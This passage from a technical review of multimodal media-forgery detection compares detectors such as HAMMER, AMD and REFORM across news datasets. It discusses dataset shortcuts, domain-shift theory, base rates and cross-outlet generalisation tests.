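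A general model like Florence-2 has learned to describe what a picture shows, not to look for traces of editing. Zhang and colleagues' model, AMD, therefore inserts a few trainable embeddings, called artifact tokens, between those of the picture and those of the caption. An encoder with fixed parameters combines them all, and a classifier uses only the artifact tokens to predict whether the pair is altered. Since the encoder cannot change, the tokens have to adapt to collect the relevant clues. With training on the New York Times, this method raised average accuracy across the five outlets from 76.9% to 82.9%. Further losses train AMD to locate the face and to detect alterations from the picture and the caption separately. The parts of the network used only for these losses are not needed after training.

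The list of options limits what such a detector can report. A replaced background fits none of AMD's six options. REFORM, the detector by Wang and colleagues, has ten options and covers replaced backgrounds, but neither list would contain the right description if a forger erased a bystander from the quay.

REFORM also writes an explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that a detector trained only on verdicts learns superficial traces, and that learning to give reasons should help it with unfamiliar forgeries. To obtain reasons for training, they gave a multimodal model called InternVL3.5 each pair together with its true label and asked it to justify that label from the visible evidence. REFORM has two decoders, one for the answer and one for the reason, and learns in three stages:

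1. It learns to reproduce the reasons, while the main encoder and the answer decoder stay fixed.
2. It learns reasons and answers together. A penalty of max(0, η − cos) applies when the embeddings of the two differ too much, where cos is their cosine similarity.
3. It produces eight outputs for each pair and receives points for each. Up to three points are for the verdict and types, two for agreement between reason and answer, one for the position of the box and one for the format. Training makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely.

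REFORM's training enforces only weak agreement between reason and answer. The second-stage penalty worked best with η = 0, where it applies only if the two embeddings point more than 90 degrees apart. In the third stage, a small language model predicts the type of edit from the reason, and REFORM is rewarded if the prediction matches its answer. A reason that names the right edit can earn this reward even if the evidence it cites is invented.

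Wang and colleagues had people check 350 of the training reasons without knowing their origin. The reasons included 84% of the true visual evidence and 82% of the textual evidence. These figures measure how much evidence the reasons left out, but not how much false evidence they added. When a model about a tenth the size of InternVL3.5 wrote the reasons instead, REFORM's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This result helps people with small budgets, but it also suggests that the quality of the reasons matters little for the verdict.

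REFORM also reaches its verdict without using its explanation, because separate decoders produce the two in parallel. Switching the explanations off raises the speed from 1 to 13 pairs a second and leaves every verdict unchanged. Learning to explain may well improve the network during training, but readers can't rely on the printed explanation to show how REFORM reached its verdict.

### Choices that affect later tests

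The high share of forgeries in these datasets makes detectors look more useful than they would be in a newsroom. Suppose a detector flags 90% of altered pairs and 10% of genuine ones. On DGM4, where 66% of pairs are altered, about 95% of its warnings would be right. If 1 in 100 pairs were altered, only 8% would be right, because there would be far more genuine pairs to flag by mistake.

If one tool makes all the examples in a class, a detector can learn the marks of that tool instead of the edit. Most of these datasets use at least two tools for face swaps, but MDSM relies on a single model for its fabricated captions. The datasets also share many tools. SimSwap and the expression editor HFGI each made some of the faces in DGM4, SAMM, MDSM, ROM and OmniFake. Testing a DGM4-trained detector on SAMM therefore introduces new captions and new celebrities, but the same face-editing programs. Some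 of the photographs may also be the same, because all five datasets draw on VisualNews.

In OmniFake, Li and colleagues edit faces in pictures with people, and use inpainting and full generation for pictures without them. Among the synthetic pictures, a detector can therefore rule out a face edit whenever a picture has no people in it, and it gets no training on generated pictures of politicians.

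Choosing the inserted face at random can add further clues to the forgery. A young man's face may end up on an elderly woman whose hair and neck are unchanged. A caption that names the inserted person, as in SAMM and MDSM, does not hide the mismatch. The edits in AutoSplice and T-IMPACT are chosen to suit each picture, which is closer to what a forger does, but they don't start from a political aim or a person someone wants to discredit.

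### Who may use the data

Shen and colleagues make SAMM's data and code public, and Li and colleagues do the same for OmniFake. Singh and colleagues release T-IMPACT's labels for non-commercial use, but the news photographs remain subject to their owners' terms.

Wang and colleagues are much more restrictive with ROM. They withhold the generation pipeline and the detailed instructions to the models. They give the data only to vetted researchers who sign an agreement, and can withdraw access if the data is misused. They put visible watermarks on the pictures they distribute and keep the high-quality originals. They also exclude pictures of minors and sensitive material from current conflicts. Zhang and colleagues apply the same policy to MDSM.

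The case for restriction is strongest for the pipeline as a whole. It turns genuine news into hundreds of thousands of matching false pictures and captions, and someone running a disinformation campaign could use it with little further work. Restricting it would do less good, though, because the individual tools are public, both papers name many of them and describe the order of the steps, and a forger who wants one convincing picture of Senator Holm does not need a pipeline. SAMM's public release, which covers a similar procedure for swapping faces and names, reduces the benefit further.

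The harm to research is more certain. Without the instructions, other researchers cannot test whether the wording of those instructions gave the fabricated captions a recognisable style, make the same forgeries with a newer model, or use the same procedure for the controlled comparison of matching and conflicting captions suggested earlier.

If only the forgeries carried a watermark, a detector could learn to rely on the watermark alone. If all pictures carry one, it still covers part of each picture, and reducing the quality can erase the faint noise and compression traces described earlier. With these changes and without the originals, other researchers may be unable to reproduce Wang and colleagues' results even with access to the data. Excluding current conflicts protects the people in those pictures, but it also leaves detectors untrained on a subject where a false picture can do great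 harm.

Limiting the data to vetted researchers seems a reasonable precaution, but withholding the pipeline from them as well is harder to justify. The team already shares the forgeries with them under an agreement, and could share the pipeline on the same terms. Other groups could then check how the training data was made without the pipeline being released to the public.

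## Why learning from synthetic forgeries can fail: the theory

A detector learns whatever separates the forgeries in its training set from the genuine pairs. If the news pairs it later classifies differ from those in the training set, what it learned may no longer apply. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

### Four kinds of shift

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) gathered the many competing names for these shifts into one list in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) restates their definitions using X for the input, here a news pair, and Y for its label, real or fake. P(X) describes how often each pair occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a given pair is fake.

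In covariate shift, the photographs change, so P(X) changes, but P(Y|X) stays the same. This would happen if the Port Calder newspaper started to store its pictures in JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025 that compresses images with a neural encoder and decoder. The compression would alter the pixels in the photograph of Mayor Tesch on the quay, but the photograph would still be genuine. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, tested nine detectors of generated pictures on genuine photographs in this format. At the strongest compression, which would reduce a picture of 1,200 × 800 pixels to about 14 kilobytes, all nine raised more false alarms. One detector's false alarm rate rose from 3% to 96%, another's only from 1% to 16%. At weaker compression, about 120 kilobytes for the same picture, five were within 5 percentage points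 of their original rates, but one still flagged 97% of the genuine photographs.

The forging tools can also change. None of the 230,000 pairs in DGM4 has a replaced background, so training on them gives a detector no examples of the fringe around a pasted figure. *DGM4+* added 5,000 pairs in which the person and the scene do not belong together. In this case the fakes are different, but the genuine pairs look the same as before.

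Third, the share of fakes can change while real and fake pairs each still look the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this label shift. This shift happens when a detector moves from DGM4, where two thirds of the pairs are altered, to a picture desk where hardly any are.

Finally, concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which can happen when people disagree about what counts as fake. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, passed genuine photographs through an autoencoder and labelled the copies fake, because they carry the decoder's traces. Nebioglu and colleagues made the same kind of copy but labelled it real, because nobody had changed what it shows. Either choice is defensible, but a detector that has learned one definition perfectly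 will misclassify every such copy under the other. A newspaper would presumably prefer the second definition, since it wants to know whether Tesch was on the quay.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, calculated how badly a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. They call the training data the source domain and the new data the target domain. (These have nothing to do with the source and target pictures of a face swap.) Here the source domain is a dataset such as DGM4, and the target domain is the news pairs in circulation. Apart from a correction for limited samples, the bound is

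target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Each error is the share of answers that a classifier gets wrong. Any two classifiers that the network could become through training disagree on some share of the source pairs and some share of the target pairs. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares for any two such classifiers. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the one for which that sum is smallest.

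The proof is short:

1. On the target domain, the detector can be wrong only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement on the target domain exceeds the rate on the source domain by at most half the divergence.
3. On the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

The bound is the sum of these terms, so if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

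Under the formula, a good score on held-out synthetic forgeries guarantees little, because it means only that the source error is small. More data of the same kind cannot help when the two domains label the same images differently. Suppose autoencoder copies of genuine photographs make up 10% of both domains and are labeled "fake" in the source and "real" in the target. Either label is wrong in one of the domains, so λ is at least 10%.

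Builders can estimate the divergence without knowing which circulating pairs are fake by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, as Ben-David and colleagues do. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the estimate is 0. If it misclassifies 10% of the pairs from each domain, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. The bound adds half of that, 0.8, so it would allow a target error of more than 80%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

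The true error may be much lower than the bound. For example, a detector might make no mistakes in either domain, where 66% of source pairs but only 1% of target pairs are altered. A trivial classifier that calls everything genuine disagrees with it on 66% of the source pairs and 1% of the target pairs, so half the divergence is at least 65%. The bound is therefore at least 65% even though the detector's error is zero. The correction for limited samples loosens the bound further. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available classifiers could label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern network, and 230,000 pairs from each domain, the correction is about 43, though no error rate can exceed 1.

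A builder usually cannot measure λ either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this normally takes some labelled target data, and labelled circulating forgeries are scarce. Reducing the divergence without tracking λ is risky. Some methods train a network to represent source and target examples so similarly that a classifier cannot tell them apart. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), the best joint error on features from one such network was much higher than on those from an ordinary pre-trained network. With forgeries, such training might remove the faint traces a detector needs.

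The bound also weights all errors equally. If 1% of circulating pairs are altered, a detector that never flags a pair has a target error of 1%. The bound is therefore more useful for listing what can go wrong than for calculating how well a detector will work.

### Shortcuts, and how to build one by accident

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut more exactly as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify by position, which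 predicted the labels in the training data as well as shape did.

A shortcut also explains how the divergence can cause errors. The network learns a rule that matches the intended one on the source domain but not on the target domain.

It is easy to create a shortcut with news photographs. Suppose researchers take 20,000 pictures that a newspaper has saved once as JPEG. They copy half into their dataset unchanged, swap a face in each of the others and save those again. JPEG describes each block of pixels by a set of numbers and rounds them to multiples of a fixed step. If the newspaper's step was 5 and the researchers' is 3, then (ignoring smaller rounding effects) the second save changes the values as follows:

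| After the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second save | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur in the untouched parts of the forgeries. A detector that checked only whether these values were missing could classify every picture in the training and test sets correctly without examining any faces. On a website that re-saves every photograph it receives, the same detector could label nearly everything fake. The random compression that Shao and colleagues applied to half of DGM4 would only weaken this clue, because the other half would keep it.

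Something similar happens if only the forgeries have passed through a latent encoder and decoder. Nebioglu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate real from inpainted pictures with an AUC of 0.94 using only the frequencies in the unedited background. A larger network reached 95% accuracy when trained on whole pictures but only 71% when trained on crops of the inpainted region. The missing context may explain some of that gap, but much of the easy evidence was evidently outside the inpainted region.

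Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) also compared genuine pictures with autoencoder copies in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*. They found more fine detail in the copies, whereas Nebioglu and colleagues found less. One detector flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small part of the highest frequencies. Compression may explain the different results. Chen and colleagues suspect that JPEG had stripped detail from their genuine pictures and that the autoencoder put some back, whereas Nebioglu and colleagues put all their pictures through the same JPEG step. If so, a detector could learn from one dataset that extra detail means fake and from another that it means real.

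### Shortcuts in published datasets

File formats are the best-documented case. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, list six datasets of generated pictures in which the fakes are PNG files, which lose no detail, while all or most of the genuine pictures had gone through JPEG compression. They tested a detector trained on part of one of these datasets, GenImage, on genuine portraits that had never been compressed. It recognised 80% of them as genuine, 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Because the portraits were genuine, they contained no traces of a generator for compression to destroy, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign of authenticity. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy compression only appeared to improve one method's detection on the same dataset, because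 it harmed the genuine pictures, which were already JPEGs, less than the fakes at first.

Picture size can have the same effect. Sundara Rajan and colleagues examined a leading detector whose fake training pictures all measured 256 × 256 pixels, while many of the genuine ones were larger. Training cropped each picture at random and resized the crop to 256 × 256, which always enlarged crops from the fakes but shrank many from the genuine pictures. The detector could classify the same picture differently when it was saved at another resolution.

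Video datasets have less obvious clues. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) reports that manipulated faces in FaceForensics++ move their mouths less than genuine ones. The test set has the same pattern, so a detector that relies on it can still do well in an ordinary evaluation. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) found that detectors did worse once real and fake videos showed the same people, which suggests they partly relied on who was in the video. News datasets carry a similar risk when the inserted faces come from a separate library of celebrities, though HAMMER's good results on unfamiliar people in SAMM are evidence against it in that dataset.

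A test on a second dataset does not always expose a shortcut, because both datasets may contain it. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, tried to separate real from fake videos without opening them. File size divided by duration gave an AUC of 0.91 on one large dataset. Classifiers trained only on that dataset's file sizes and durations still scored about 0.85 on another, FakeAVCeleb. On a third, DFDC, file size alone was no better than chance. Astrid and Foteinopoulou could not establish the cause, and they did not test whether detectors that analyze the video itself rely on the same clue. Still, their result means success on another team's dataset is weaker evidence of transfer if both teams processed their fakes in similar ways.

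Shen and colleagues criticise the contradictions between picture and caption in DGM4. These are harder to classify, because they are a shortcut only if most circulating forgeries lack them, and we can't tell from the training set whether that is true.

### When forgeries are rare

Even a detector that has learned no shortcuts can raise mostly false alarms, as the earlier newsroom example showed. Halving the share of genuine pairs it wrongly flags, from 10% to 5%, does not prevent this. The table shows the result for 10,000 pairs if the detector still catches 90% of the altered ones, first with DGM4's share of forgeries and then with 1% forgeries.

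| | 66% altered | 1% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs | 6,600 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 5,940 | 90 |
| False alarms | 170 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 97% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 95% |

When forgeries are rare, accuracy is higher and recall and AUC stay the same, so these measures don't reflect the fall in precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If 1% of pairs are altered, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of genuine pairs for half its alarms to be correct. To match the 97% precision it achieved on DGM4's mix, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 3,800 genuine pairs.

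The 1% is an illustration. *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (Axios, 2024) reports that, according to Meta, AI content made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation during major elections in 2024. That figure is a share of misinformation rather than of all news pairs, leaves out edits made without AI, and predates the current image generators.

If only the share of fakes has changed since training, Bayes' theorem can correct a detector's scores, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. Suppose a detector is trained on DGM4, where the odds of a pair being altered were about 1.97 to 1, and then used where the odds are 1 to 99. If it gives a pair a 90% probability of being altered, that is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying 9 by (1/99)/1.97 gives corrected odds of 0.046, or a probability of about 4%. The original score would have to exceed about 99.5% before the pair was more likely altered than not.

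The correction requires the share of altered pairs on the new website, which Lipton and colleagues estimate from how often the detector raises an alarm. With the rates above, if the detector flags 5.85% of all pairs, the estimated share is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 1%. But if the true share is 1% and the detector wrongly flags 6% of genuine pairs on the new website instead of 5%, the same calculation gives 2.2%. The method works only if genuine and altered pairs look as they did before, and when forgeries are rare, even a small change in the photographs can make the estimate badly wrong.

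### What experiments should find

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors, provided the detector and its threshold stay the same.

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Different photographs | Use the same forging tools on pictures from a new outlet | More misses, more false alarms or both |
| Different forging tools | Use a new tool on the same photographs | More misses but no more false alarms |
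| Different share of fakes | Mix the same kinds of pairs in new proportions | Precision changes, but recall and AUC do not |
| Different definition of fake | Label the same pictures by both definitions | Errors concentrate on the disputed cases, however large the training set |
| Shortcut in the processing | Save or encode genuine pictures exactly as the forgeries were | More false alarms, though nobody edited anything |

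A single test can mix several of these changes. A new outlet brings new faces and places, but also its own image sizes and compression. A detector may miss forgeries from a new tool because the tool leaves different traces, or because the detector relied on a file format that only the old forgeries shared. Researchers can rule out the file format by saving real and fake pictures in the same one. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), for instance, tests on a collection that stores both in raw format.

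The bound guarantees that the detector will work on the new data if the source error, the divergence and λ are all small. If the divergence is large, the detector may fail or work well, and testing it is the only way to find out.

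## Controlled tests: new outlets, new forging tools, new kinds of picture

Researchers measure how much a detector depends on the news outlet it learned from by training it on one outlet's pictures and captions and testing it on another's. DGM4, MDSM and ROM suit this test because each covers several outlets and alters their picture-caption pairs with the same forging tools. An unfamiliar face swapper therefore cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

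### A different newspaper

Zhang and colleagues trained HAMMER on the Guardian portion of DGM4. It was 78.3% accurate on other image-caption pairs from the Guardian, but only 65.0% on USA Today, 63.5% on the Washington Post and 55.0% on the BBC. If about 66% of each outlet's pairs are altered, as in DGM4 overall, a program that labeled every pair "altered" would have been more accurate than HAMMER on the last three outlets.

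HAMMER's mean average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell, from 66.8% on the Guardian to between 40% and 41% elsewhere. A badly placed threshold could therefore explain only part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues ran the same test with REFORM, their detector that also writes explanations. The table compares its accuracy with that of AMD, which does not write explanations.

| Outlet | AMD | REFORM | REFORM's lead |
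|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian (used for training) | 84.6% | 91.1% | +6.5 |
| USA Today | 70.6% | 72.0% | +1.3 |
| Washington Post | 70.3% | 72.8% | +2.6 |
| BBC | 72.4% | 70.7% | −1.7 |

Most of REFORM's lead disappears outside the Guardian. The published averages, which include the Guardian, are 76.7% for REFORM and 74.5% for AMD. Over the three unfamiliar outlets alone, they are 71.8% and 71.1%. These verdicts give little support to Wang and colleagues' argument that learning to reason helps a detector on unfamiliar news. REFORM did keep a large lead in naming the type of edit, with a mean average precision of 59% on USA Today and 60% on the Washington Post, against 43% for AMD on both.

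AMD also located altered faces less accurately outside the Guardian, although the same programs had altered them. Its average intersection over union fell from 0.81 on the Guardian to between 0.39 and 0.45 elsewhere. Wrong verdicts probably explain some of the drop, because AMD draws no box when it judges a pair genuine. Its precision on altered words changed much less, from 83% on the Guardian to between 76% and 84% elsewhere, but precision does not count the altered words that AMD missed.

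Accuracy usually fell less on MDSM and ROM than on DGM4. The last column of the next table averages only the outlets that the detector had not trained on.

| Dataset and training outlet | Detector | Same outlet | Other outlets, range | Other outlets, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSM, New York Times | HAMMER | 79.2% | 67.4–71.5% | 68.9% |
| | AMD | 92.2% | 78.6–86.1% | 81.9% |
| MDSM, Guardian | HAMMER | 78.5% | 61.9–81.3% | 73.3% |
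| | AMD | 91.4% | 84.3–89.7% | 87.4% |
| ROM, New York Times | HAMMER | 81.5% | 67.9–73.6% | 70.1% |
| | AMD | 94.1% | 80.1–88.5% | 83.9% |
| | REFORM | 96.7% | 83.4–90.3% | 86.1% |
| ROM, Guardian | HAMMER | 90.7% | 63.5–80.0% | 69.7% |
| | AMD | 91.1% | 71.5–83.4% | 75.2% |
| | REFORM | 94.0% | 74.4–82.0% | 78.4% |

On ROM, REFORM beats AMD by an average of 2 to 3 points on unfamiliar outlets, about the same as its lead on the training outlet. This result supports Wang and colleagues' argument better than their DGM4 results do, although ROM is their own dataset.

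Neither the Guardian nor the New York Times is clearly better to train on. AMD did better on unfamiliar outlets after training on the Guardian in MDSM, but after training on the New York Times in ROM. Training on more kinds of forgery does not guarantee better transfer either. After training on the Guardian, HAMMER was 12 points more accurate on that paper in ROM than in MDSM, which has fewer kinds of forgery, but its average accuracy on other outlets was almost 4 points lower. The test sets also differ, so this comparison is rough.

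The BBC results are the strangest. After training on the Guardian, HAMMER did worst on the BBC in DGM4, at 55.0%, but in MDSM it scored 81.3% on the BBC, higher than on the Guardian itself. Both datasets take their BBC pictures from VisualNews, so the look of BBC photographs can't fully explain the difference. The two teams selected image-caption pairs differently, and the share of altered pairs may also vary between outlets, which would affect accuracy. Tests on the New York Times are further complicated because its pictures come from GoodNews and N24News, whose makers may have stored them at different sizes or compression levels from those in VisualNews.

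### The newest DGM4 scores

Papers on DGM4 more often use its standard split, in which the training and test sets contain the same four outlets. HAMMER was 86.4% accurate on this split in 2023. *M4-BLIP* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added a network that examines the cropped face and reached 86.9%. *Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (Yeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.8%, with an AUC of 0.970. Its detector, EFR, is a multimodal language model that gives its verdict, a face box and the altered words, and then must cite evidence at those same places.

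Yeh and colleagues describe the real-or-fake part of the task as close to saturation. That is true of the standard split, but the best detector in the Guardian test was only about 72% accurate on unfamiliar outlets. Neither new paper gives a score for an outlet missing from the training set. Wu and colleagues present three examples from other datasets to illustrate that their detector generalises, but three are far too few to measure how well it does so.

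EFR's results also suggest that rewarding a detector for locating evidence correctly does little to improve its verdicts. Yeh and colleagues trained EFR with five combinations of rewards, some of which covered the face box, the altered words and the agreement between evidence and answer. Accuracy stayed between 90.78% and 90.84%.

They also report that the score of a detector that answers in words can depend on how it is calculated. EFR's mean average precision was 90.4% when they calculated it from the probabilities of the possible answers, but 81.6% when they used only the answer it gave. REFORM's large lead over AMD in naming the type of edit is therefore hard to interpret unless both scores were calculated the same way.

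### Changing the tool and the source separately

The outlet tests keep the forging tools the same, but a newspaper would also meet unfamiliar tools. Nichols and colleagues built their dataset, AUDITS, to test changes in picture source and forging tool separately and together. It contains 530,640 pictures: 311,989 news photographs from VisualNews and 218,651 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The team applied eleven diffusion-based editing methods to both. Nine replace an object or part of the scene, one removes an object and one adds an object. The methods range from Blended Diffusion, from 2022, to recent tools such as a FLUX inpainting model and Adobe's Firefly. The team used some methods for training and kept others for the test.

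The detectors in this test receive no captions, and their main task is to mark the altered pixels. AUC here therefore compares the scores of individual pixels rather than those of whole image-caption pairs.

Diffusion tools also change pixels outside the region selected for editing, so Nichols and colleagues sort pixels into three groups. They label pixels inside the region as manipulated. They label pixels outside it as ambiguous if the average squared difference between the old and new colour values, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.0025, and as authentic otherwise. That threshold corresponds to a difference of about 13 brightness levels out of 255, close to the typical error of Stable Diffusion's older autoencoder.

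Ambiguous pixels are treated as untouched but given half the normal weight. Suppose a detector flags 130 pixels as manipulated, of which 80 are manipulated, 40 ambiguous and 10 authentic. Its precision is 80/(80 + 20 + 10) = 0.73, whereas with full weight it would be 80/130 = 0.62. The team could have avoided ambiguous pixels by pasting the original surroundings back, but didn't because ordinary users of these tools rarely do so.

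The table gives the AUC of four detectors on altered news pictures. MMFusion combines a picture with filtered versions that bring out noise, and EVP adapts a general image network. SIDA builds on a multimodal language model, and PSCC-Net is an older network for locating edits.

| Detector | Trained on news, familiar tools | Trained on news, new tools | Trained on everyday pictures, familiar tools | Trained on everyday pictures, new tools |
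|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 0.968 | 0.738 | 0.886 | 0.565 |
| EVP | 0.932 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.635 |
| SIDA | 0.825 | 0.752 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.891 | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.457 |

New forging tools hurt MMFusion and PSCC-Net more than a new source of pictures did, while the new source hurt EVP and SIDA more. When both changed, MMFusion lost 0.40, more than the sum of its separate losses (0.31), and did little better than guessing. For the other three detectors, the combined loss was no larger than the sum of the separate losses.

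Training on news pictures carried over better than training on everyday ones. On altered everyday pictures, EVP scored 0.858 after training on news and 0.859 after training on everyday pictures. In the other direction, the change of source cost it 0.19. (Nichols and colleagues' text gives MMFusion's loss from a new source as 8 points for a detector trained on news and tested on everyday pictures, but by their own table it lost about 4 points that way and 8 the other way.)

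The size of the edits may explain part of this asymmetry. About 82% of the edits in the everyday pictures cover less than a quarter of the image, compared with 53% in the news pictures. A detector trained on everyday pictures has therefore seen few large edits, so testing it on news pictures changes the size of the edits as well as the source of the pictures. Nichols and colleagues suspect that detectors also mistake an unfamiliar kind of picture for evidence of editing. But if that raised the scores of altered and untouched pixels equally, their ranking, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same.

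The detectors generally marked very little of large edits, because they tended to label pixels authentic unless the evidence was strong. EVP and MMFusion also did well on edited people across the two sources but much worse on edited skies. Both findings suggest that replaced backgrounds may be hard to detect, since they cover most of a picture and often include the sky.

### Genuine pictures and individual tools

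The table above covers only altered pictures, but most pictures a newspaper receives are genuine. When Nichols and colleagues added genuine pictures and dropped the special weighting, MMFusion's AUC on news pictures with familiar forging tools was 0.830 after training on news and 0.769 after training on everyday pictures. Training on a different source lowered the AUC by about as much as before, but from a much lower starting point.

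Another test measured how well PSCC-Net classified whole pictures as genuine or altered, which is closer to what a picture desk needs. On news pictures, its AUC was 0.69 after training on news and 0.41 after training on everyday pictures. A score below 0.5 means that PSCC-Net tended to rate genuine news photographs as more likely to be altered than the ones that were. On everyday pictures, its AUC was 0.93 after training on everyday pictures and 0.66 after training on news.

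The result for new tools also depends heavily on which tools researchers choose. Nichols and colleagues list separate scores for four recent ones, again using detectors trained and tested on news pictures. EVP scored 0.89 on the Stable Diffusion model SDXL, 0.83 on FLUX inpainting and 0.75 on Firefly, but only 0.54 on HD-Painter. MMFusion scored 0.80 on SDXL and between 0.48 and 0.52 on the other three. If they had tested only SDXL, both detectors would have seemed to transfer well.

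Transfer between older and newer methods of forgery was also poor. The researchers trained one version of EVP on DEFACTO, a 2019 dataset with traditional edits such as pasted objects, and another on inpainted everyday pictures. On everyday pictures edited with familiar diffusion tools, the DEFACTO version scored 0.69 and the inpainting version 0.86. On DEFACTO's pasted objects, the DEFACTO version scored 0.97 and the inpainting version 0.66. A version trained on both datasets scored 0.89 on the everyday pictures and 0.96 on the pasted objects, so EVP can evidently learn both kinds of trace when it is trained on both.

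### General remedies and the effect of quality

Machine-learning researchers have developed domain-generalisation methods, which are meant to make a network less dependent on the data it trained on. Nichols and colleagues tried four:

- SWAD averages a network's internal numbers over many steps of its training.
- Model soups average several separately trained networks.
- MIRO keeps a network's features close to those of a large pre-trained model.
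- URM encourages a network to spread its features evenly.

With a new source, the four methods' effect on EVP depended on which kind of picture it was trained on. After training on everyday pictures, all four raised its AUC on news, from 0.744 to between 0.776 and 0.842. After training on news, only MIRO raised its AUC on everyday pictures, from 0.858 to 0.921, while the other three lowered it to between 0.761 and 0.838. All four harmed EVP on new tools, lowering its AUC on news from 0.816 to between 0.726 and 0.777, and none helped when both source and tools changed. On news pictures, SWAD had almost the opposite effect on MMFusion, so its results on one detector did not predict its results on the other. It raised MMFusion's AUC from 0.738 to 0.807 on new tools and from 0.565 to 0.627 with both changes, but slightly lowered it for a new source alone.

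The team also asked whether detectors catch clumsy edits more easily. Three paid online workers looked at each of 4,950 pictures, with the edited object marked, and judged whether the object looked realistic. A majority vote sorted 3,412 of the pictures into 1,905 of high quality and 1,507 of low quality.

After training on news pictures, EVP had an AUC of 0.809 on the low-quality news edits and 0.807 on the high-quality ones. For each of the four detectors compared, AUC differed by no more than about 0.02 between the two groups, whichever pictures the detector had trained on. The pixel traces they use apparently have little to do with what people notice. However, the pictures in the survey came mostly from older tools, so even the high-quality group may not match the best current edits.

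The kind of object swapped in mattered just as little. The researchers replaced objects in 100 news pictures, either with something of the same kind or with something different that suited the scene, such as a bicycle in place of a car. EVP scored 0.58 on the same-kind replacements and 0.59 on the others.

### A kind of forgery missing from the training set

Detectors that compare pictures and captions could in principle recognise a new kind of forgery by its content, even if it leaves unfamiliar traces. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, train multimodal language models to look for conflicting facts, such as a president receiving a football award. They had other models write down which two things conflict in each of 14,000 forgeries from SAMM. Training then moves the embeddings of those two things apart.

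Shen and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one type of forgery at a time. They trained each detector on 1,000 pairs, which included genuine pairs and the remaining types of forgery, and tested it on genuine pairs and the missing type. On MDSM, the two versions of CORE beat the best competing detector by more than 14 and 12 points.

The missing types were not entirely new to CORE, because SAMM and MDSM share some face-editing tools. CORE may have learned from SAMM to recognize the marks these tools leave. When Shen and colleagues increased the number of SAMM examples from 14,000 to 38,000, accuracy fell slightly on all four test datasets. They suspect that the model was starting to learn features specific to SAMM.

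Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that training on one dataset can harm performance on another. With the SAMM stage and 500 training pairs from MDSM, CORE was 74.1% accurate on MDSM. Without the SAMM stage, it was 70.3% accurate. When the SAMM stage trained it only to state the conflict in words, and not to move the embeddings apart, accuracy was 59.3%, which is 11 points lower than with no SAMM training.

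### Absurd backgrounds

A training set can also leave out a whole kind of picture. DGM4, for example, has no replaced backgrounds. *DGM4+* tested HAMMER on news-style pictures of people in absurd places, such as a teacher addressing students on Mars. HAMMER correctly classified only 19.1% of them as altered.

The figure is weak evidence about replaced backgrounds. Every item in the test is fake, so accuracy is just the share that HAMMER flagged. A program that flagged everything would score 100%, and the test does not measure how often HAMMER would wrongly flag genuine pairs with similar captions and compression.

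The pictures are also entirely generated, rather than edited from photographs. OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 made each one, including the person, from a description of a role, an event and one of about 250 strange settings. They therefore have no swapped face and no border between a real person and a new scene. HAMMER may have failed because it had never trained on generated pictures, whatever the background. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use the same generator to put the teacher in an ordinary classroom. If HAMMER missed those pictures just as often, the strange backgrounds would not explain its failure.

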